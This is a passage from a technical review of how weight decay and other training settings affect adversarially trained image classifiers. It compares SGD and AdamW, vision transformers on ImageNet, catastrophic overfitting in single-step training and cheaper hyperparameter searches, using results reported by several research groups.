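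The measured gains give only limited support to the theory. On WRN-28-10, the method raised AutoAttack accuracy from 50.80% to 51.66% for PGD-AT and from 51.91% to 55.23% for TRADES. The gains were almost the same with extra training images (0.7 and 3.3 points), which fits the idea that more data can't remove the ε term. The PGD-AT baselines came from Gowal and colleagues, whose weight averaging had already raised accuracy by 1.5 points without extra images and 0.7 with them. For PGD-AT, the new method therefore did no better than plain averaging, despite its guarantee.

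## Do the best settings carry over to other models, data and optimisers?

The usual λ of 0.0005 suits residual networks trained with SGD on CIFAR-10, but it doesn't carry over directly to other optimisers. One group got its best results with AdamW at a λ of 0.5, a thousand times the usual value. On ImageNet, published results conflict on whether λ matters much.

### Adam and AdamW on CIFAR-10

Pang and colleagues compared six optimisers using PGD-AT and a piecewise schedule. Four are versions of SGD: ordinary momentum, Nesterov momentum, and two forms of gradient centralisation (GC and GCC), which shifts gradients so that their mean is zero. The table gives accuracies in percent.

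| Optimiser | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, PGD-10 | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WRN-34-10, clean | WRN-34-10, PGD-10 | WRN-34-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, momentum | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| SGD, Nesterov | 82.83 | 53.78 | 48.22 | 86.80 | 56.34 | 51.93 |
| SGD-GC | 82.77 | 53.62 | 48.33 | 86.70 | 56.06 | 51.75 |
| SGD-GCC | 82.93 | 53.40 | 48.51 | 86.67 | 56.14 | 51.65 |
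| Adam | 83.20 | 48.87 | 44.04 | 81.00 | 52.54 | 46.52 |
| AdamW | 81.68 | 46.58 | 42.39 | 80.72 | 50.32 | 45.79 |

The versions of SGD perform almost equally well. Under AutoAttack, Adam is 4.5 to 5.7 points less robust than SGD with momentum, and AdamW is 6.1 to 6.4 points less robust. On ResNet-18, Adam has the highest clean accuracy of the six optimisers, so its lower robustness again doesn't show up in clean accuracy.

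The comparison is probably unfair to Adam and AdamW. Pang and colleagues started both at a learning rate of 0.0001 and describe no search over η or λ for either. If they kept their default λ of 0.0005, AdamW had almost no weight decay. Each update would shrink the weights by a fraction

ηλ = 0.0001 × 0.0005 = 0.00000005

so a weight that received no gradient would lose only 0.2% of its size in the 100 epochs before the first learning-rate drop. With SGD and momentum, the same λ shrinks such a weight by a factor of e every five epochs. To match that, AdamW would need a λ of 5 at this learning rate, although the best value could be quite different.

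AdamW's 6.4-point deficit on WRN-34-10 is close to the 5.1 points that Gowal and colleagues lost when they trained a similar network with SGD and no weight decay. This is consistent with AdamW doing badly because it had too little weight decay, but doesn't prove it, since the learning rate may also have been wrong.

Adam's small lead over AdamW supports the same conclusion. Adam divides the decay term by the gradient's typical size, so for a weight whose gradients are around 0.001, the decay is about a thousand times stronger than in AdamW at the same λ. In ordinary training, AdamW did better when Loshchilov and Hutter tuned both optimisers.

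The results are a good reason to retune a PGD-AT setup when switching it from SGD to Adam. They don't show that Adam produces less robust networks than SGD once tuned, and Stutz and colleagues reported that Adam improved robustness in their experiments.

### Activation functions

Four activation functions (ELU, CELU, SELU and tanh) needed a weight decay λ of 0.00005 instead of the usual 0.0005 in the experiments by Pang and colleagues. Their negative outputs alone don't explain this, because Leaky ReLU and GELU can also output negative values and still reached 53.25% and 52.21% accuracy under PGD-10 on ResNet-18 at 0.0005, close to ReLU. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, did best at 54.30%.

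These results include only one λ for each activation function, so the ranking might change if λ were tuned separately for each. ELU, at 52.08%, is 1.5 points behind ReLU, and a λ between 0.00005 and 0.0005 might close that gap.

### Vision transformers on ImageNet

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and combines information from all of them using attention, which gives more weight to the patches most relevant to each other. The usual recipe for non-adversarial training uses AdamW, weight decay of λ = 0.05 and heavy data augmentation, which blends, recolours and partly erases the training images. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) found in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* that this recipe works poorly for adversarial training.

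To save computation, they searched for a better recipe using 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and XCiT-N12, a small transformer with 3 million weights. The attack limit was 4/255. They first chose a warm-up for the attack, then the augmentation, and finally λ. Of seven values of λ, 0.5 gave the highest clean accuracy and the highest robust accuracy, 42.0% under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. The other six gave robust accuracies between 38.7% and 40.9%.

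They then trained the larger XCiT-S12 on all of ImageNet, adding one change at a time.

| Recipe | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual recipe for ordinary training | 71.68 | 28.70 |
| + attack limit raised gradually over 10 epochs | 71.98 | 29.36 |
| + light augmentation | 71.70 | 38.78 |
| + λ = 0.5 instead of 0.05 | 72.34 | 41.78 |

The larger λ adds 3.0 points of robust accuracy and 0.6 points of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues gained a similar 3.5 points by raising λ from 0.0002 to 0.0005, a much smaller relative increase. Lighter augmentation helped about three times as much as the larger λ. The order of the changes may matter, because Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that the larger λ replaces some of the regularisation from heavy augmentation. If so, raising λ while keeping heavy augmentation could help less or even do harm.

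The new λ of 0.5 didn't work for every network. PoolFormer-M12, which replaces attention with simple averaging, became so unstable at 0.5 that training collapsed, so it was trained at 0.05 instead. DeiT-S, another transformer, and ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, both trained successfully at 0.5. The full recipe raised DeiT-S's accuracy under AutoAttack from 32.7% to 37.9%, but the paper doesn't report how much of this gain came from λ.

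Advice about warm-up doesn't carry over either. Raising the attack limit gradually over 20 epochs improved XCiT-N12 from 30.5% to 34.9% in the small-scale search, but Pang and colleagues found almost no benefit from a similar warm-up on ResNet-18. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that transformers need the easier start because, unlike convolutional networks, they have little built-in structure suited to images.

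### Why AdamW needs a larger number

The AdamW value of 0.5 is a thousand times the usual SGD value, but it doesn't produce a thousand times as much decay. The next table shows how many updates each setting takes to shrink a weight that receives no gradient by a factor of e at the peak learning rate. The last column gives the approximate length of the run.

| Setting | Peak η | λ | Updates to shrink by e | Updates in the run |
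|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 2,000 | 43,000 |
| AdamW, CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 20,000,000 | 43,000 |
| AdamW, XCiT-S12, usual λ | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 40,000 | 275,000 |
| AdamW, XCiT-S12, larger λ | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 4,000 | 275,000 |

AdamW with a weight decay of 0.5 shrinks weights that receive no gradient half as fast per update as SGD with 0.0005. This is because AdamW's learning rate is 200 times smaller, and momentum multiplies the effect of SGD's decay by ten but doesn't affect AdamW's. The CIFAR-10 row for AdamW is the outlier because it assumes the default λ, which gives too little decay to matter during the run.

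The gradient part of the update differs as well. SGD takes larger steps when gradients are larger, but AdamW moves each weight by roughly η whatever the size of its gradients. If these steps were random, each would add about η² to the square of the weight, while decay would remove 2ηλ times that square. The two balance when

w² = η/(2λ), which makes each step √(2ηλ) times the size of the weight

At η = 0.0005, a typical weight would settle near 0.07 for λ = 0.05 and near 0.02 for λ = 0.5. The larger λ would therefore make each step about three times as large relative to the weight. Real gradient steps aren't random, so this is only a rough guide.

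Part of the transformer's gain from a larger λ could therefore come from faster learning, as with SGD in layers followed by batch normalisation. This argument applies best to layers where the scale of the weights doesn't matter. XCiT has some of these layers because its attention rescales certain vectors to length 1. Debenedetti and colleagues varied λ but not η in their ablations. Raising η at λ = 0.05 would show whether faster learning alone can produce the same gain.

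### An ImageNet recipe that isn't sensitive to λ

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, also used AdamW but kept λ at 0.05. They report that varying it around this value had no impact on robustness. Weight averaging also had little or no effect, although it added 1.5 points for Gowal and colleagues on CIFAR-10.

They also disagree with Debenedetti and colleagues about augmentation. Their setup differs mainly in that they started adversarial training from a network already trained on unaltered ImageNet images. With that start, heavy augmentation helped the convolutional network ConvNeXt-T and did not harm the vision transformer ViT-S, as the table shows.

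| Recipe | ConvNeXt-T, AutoAttack (%) | ViT-S, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random start, basic augmentation, 50 epochs | 37.1 | 31.8 |
| + start from an ordinarily trained network | 41.6 | 39.1 |
| + heavy augmentation | 46.5 | 39.2 |
| + 300 epochs instead of 50 | 48.6 | 44.0 |

ConvNeXt-T reached 46.5% robust accuracy on ImageNet after 50 epochs of adversarial training with a weight decay (λ) of 0.05. Debenedetti and colleagues trained the same network for 110 epochs with a λ of 0.5, light augmentation and random initialisation, and reached 44.4%. High robust accuracy on ImageNet therefore does not require a large λ, at least when training starts from a good network.

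The two findings about λ may not contradict each other. In the search on 100 classes, five of the seven values gave robust accuracies within 1.3 points of each other, and only λ = 0.5 stood out clearly. Someone who tried only a few of those five values would also conclude that λ makes little difference. Heavy augmentation could reduce the differences further by regularising the model in some of the same ways as weight decay.

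Less overfitting is another possible reason. Training six times as long on ImageNet raised robust accuracy by 2.1 points for ConvNeXt-T and 4.8 for ViT-S, whereas long runs on CIFAR-10 often lower it. If a network is still improving after 50 epochs, weight decay has less overfitting to prevent. But overfitting can still be severe on ImageNet despite its size, as Rice and colleagues found.

Both recipes use a cosine learning-rate schedule with warm-up, and neither group reports comparing it with a piecewise schedule. The best evidence on how more data changes the effect of the schedule is still the CIFAR-10 comparison by Gowal and colleagues, in which extra images reduced the effect of the schedule but not that of λ. A larger dataset may therefore make the schedule easier to choose, but λ may still need attention.

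### L2 penalties in single-step training

Weight decay limits other kinds of overfitting, but Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that an L2 penalty alone doesn't prevent catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse of robustness in single-step training. In results averaged over three runs, networks trained with the penalty still lost their robustness late in training.

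The main experiments use a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an attack limit of 16/255, twice the usual limit. Without extra protection, single-step training from a random starting point ended with 80.8% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy under both PGD-10 and AutoAttack.

Zhao and colleagues noticed that the collapsed networks had a few weights far larger than the rest of their layer. They added a penalty aimed at these outliers. With m as the average absolute weight in a layer, and leaving out a tiny constant, the penalty on a weight w is

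exp( |w − m|/m − 10 ) · |w − m|

The exponential factor is about 0.0025 for a positive weight five times the average and about 55 for one 15 times the average. The gradient of an L2 penalty is only three times as large for the second weight as for the first. It shrinks both by the same proportion, so the decay step alone leaves the second weight three times as large.

With the outlier penalty, none of the three runs collapsed. The final network reached 36.2% accuracy under PGD-10 and 15.7% under AutoAttack, and clean accuracy fell to 74.8%. Clipping the outliers to a fixed multiple of the average was less reliable, and networks trained that way could collapse again at any point in training.

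Outliers may be a symptom of the collapse rather than its cause. An earlier method that penalises differences between predictions on clean and attacked images also kept all three runs stable, even though it doesn't target large weights, and it scored 15.8% under AutoAttack. It is clearer that a researcher shouldn't rely on weight decay to prevent a collapse, although Pang and colleagues gained about one point from a larger λ in FastAT runs that had not collapsed.

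### Settings from ordinary training

Tuning on ordinary training takes much less compute than tuning on PGD-AT, but it can lead to the wrong choice. Debenedetti and colleagues compared the usual recipe, which has heavy augmentation and a λ of 0.05, with their own on three networks. In ordinary training, the usual recipe gave 1.2 to 2.2 points more clean accuracy. In adversarial training, it was 13.1 points worse on XCiT-S12 and 5.2 points worse on DeiT-S, and ConvNeXt-T failed to train with it. The recipes differ in several ways, so the difference in λ explains only part of this reversal.

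Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, studied the question on a larger scale. They tested 19,208 configurations in about 50,000 GPU hours. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a ResNet-18 on SVHN and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Many runs began with ordinary training and then switched to adversarial training.

The experiments compared using the same learning rate, momentum and batch size in both phases with choosing them separately for each phase. Each setting had two possible values, so choosing them separately increased the number of combinations from 320 to 2,560. On average, the best configuration with separate settings had 5% less robust error and 9% less clean error than the best with shared settings. These are relative reductions, so a robust error of 50% would fall to 47.5%.

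The advantage of separate settings is modest, and the comparison somewhat favours them. The larger set includes every shared configuration, so its best result can't be worse, and with eight times as many combinations, its best result is also more likely to benefit from chance. Mendes and colleagues also report much larger reductions in robust error, of up to 43%, but these include comparisons with poor settings for the ordinary phase.

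The configurations that gained most used lower learning rates and smaller batches in the adversarial phase. Mendes and colleagues suggest that a network already trained on clean images needs only small adjustments to resist attacks. Lower rates and smaller batches are therefore reasonable for adapting an existing network, but the results provide little evidence about PGD-AT from a random start. They provide none about weight decay or the shape of the schedule, because the study varied neither.

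In an earlier study, *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019) concluded that no single combination of settings works well everywhere. According to Mendes and colleagues, the study looked at the attack limit and the share of attacked images in each batch. Duesterwald and colleagues recommend an automatic search that maximises robustness while keeping the loss of clean accuracy within a chosen limit.

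### Settings from cheaper attacks

A search can also save time by using fewer attack steps during training. Mendes and colleagues trained the same configurations with 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps and checked whether settings that did well with fewer steps also did well with 20. With 5 or 10 steps, the correlation between the errors was always above 80% and usually above 90%. With one step, it was above 95% on ImageNet but as low as 53% in other cases, mainly for robust error at larger attack limits. Catastrophic overfitting is a likely reason, since it can ruin a single-step run whose settings would work well with a stronger attack.

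The median configuration took 42% less time to train with 5 steps than with 20, and 54% less with one step. Five steps therefore give most of the time saving of one step, with much less risk of a misleading result.

Mendes and colleagues built this into an automatic search that chooses both the number of attack steps and the number of epochs for each trial. On SVHN, it found an equally good configuration 2.1 times as fast as a search that varied only the number of epochs. The speed-up was 1.28 times on ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 the search took 22 hours instead of 32.

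A high correlation across all configurations doesn't guarantee that the best settings with a five-step attack are also the best with 20 steps. A few very bad learning rates can produce a strong correlation even if the order of the top configurations is nearly random. A more useful measure would be how much robust accuracy a researcher loses by training with 20 steps at the settings that looked best with five.

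The available results suggest that training that uses less compute may show which λ is better, but only by a small margin. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, the larger λ helped both PGD-AT and FastAT, but the gain with FastAT was small enough to be mistaken for chance. Shortening the runs is riskier. Mendes and colleagues trained for at most 16 epochs, while Ghiasi and colleagues found that the best λ on CIFAR-100 changed tenfold between 100 and 300 epochs.

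The best settings also depend on the attack used for testing. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) compared transfer attacks, which an attacker prepares on a different network, with query attacks, which repeatedly query the target network and use its outputs. Lowering the learning rate improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%, while raising it improved robustness to query attacks by up to 28%. PGD and most of AutoAttack use the target network's gradients, so settings chosen using these attacks may not be the best against an attacker who has no access to the network's weights.
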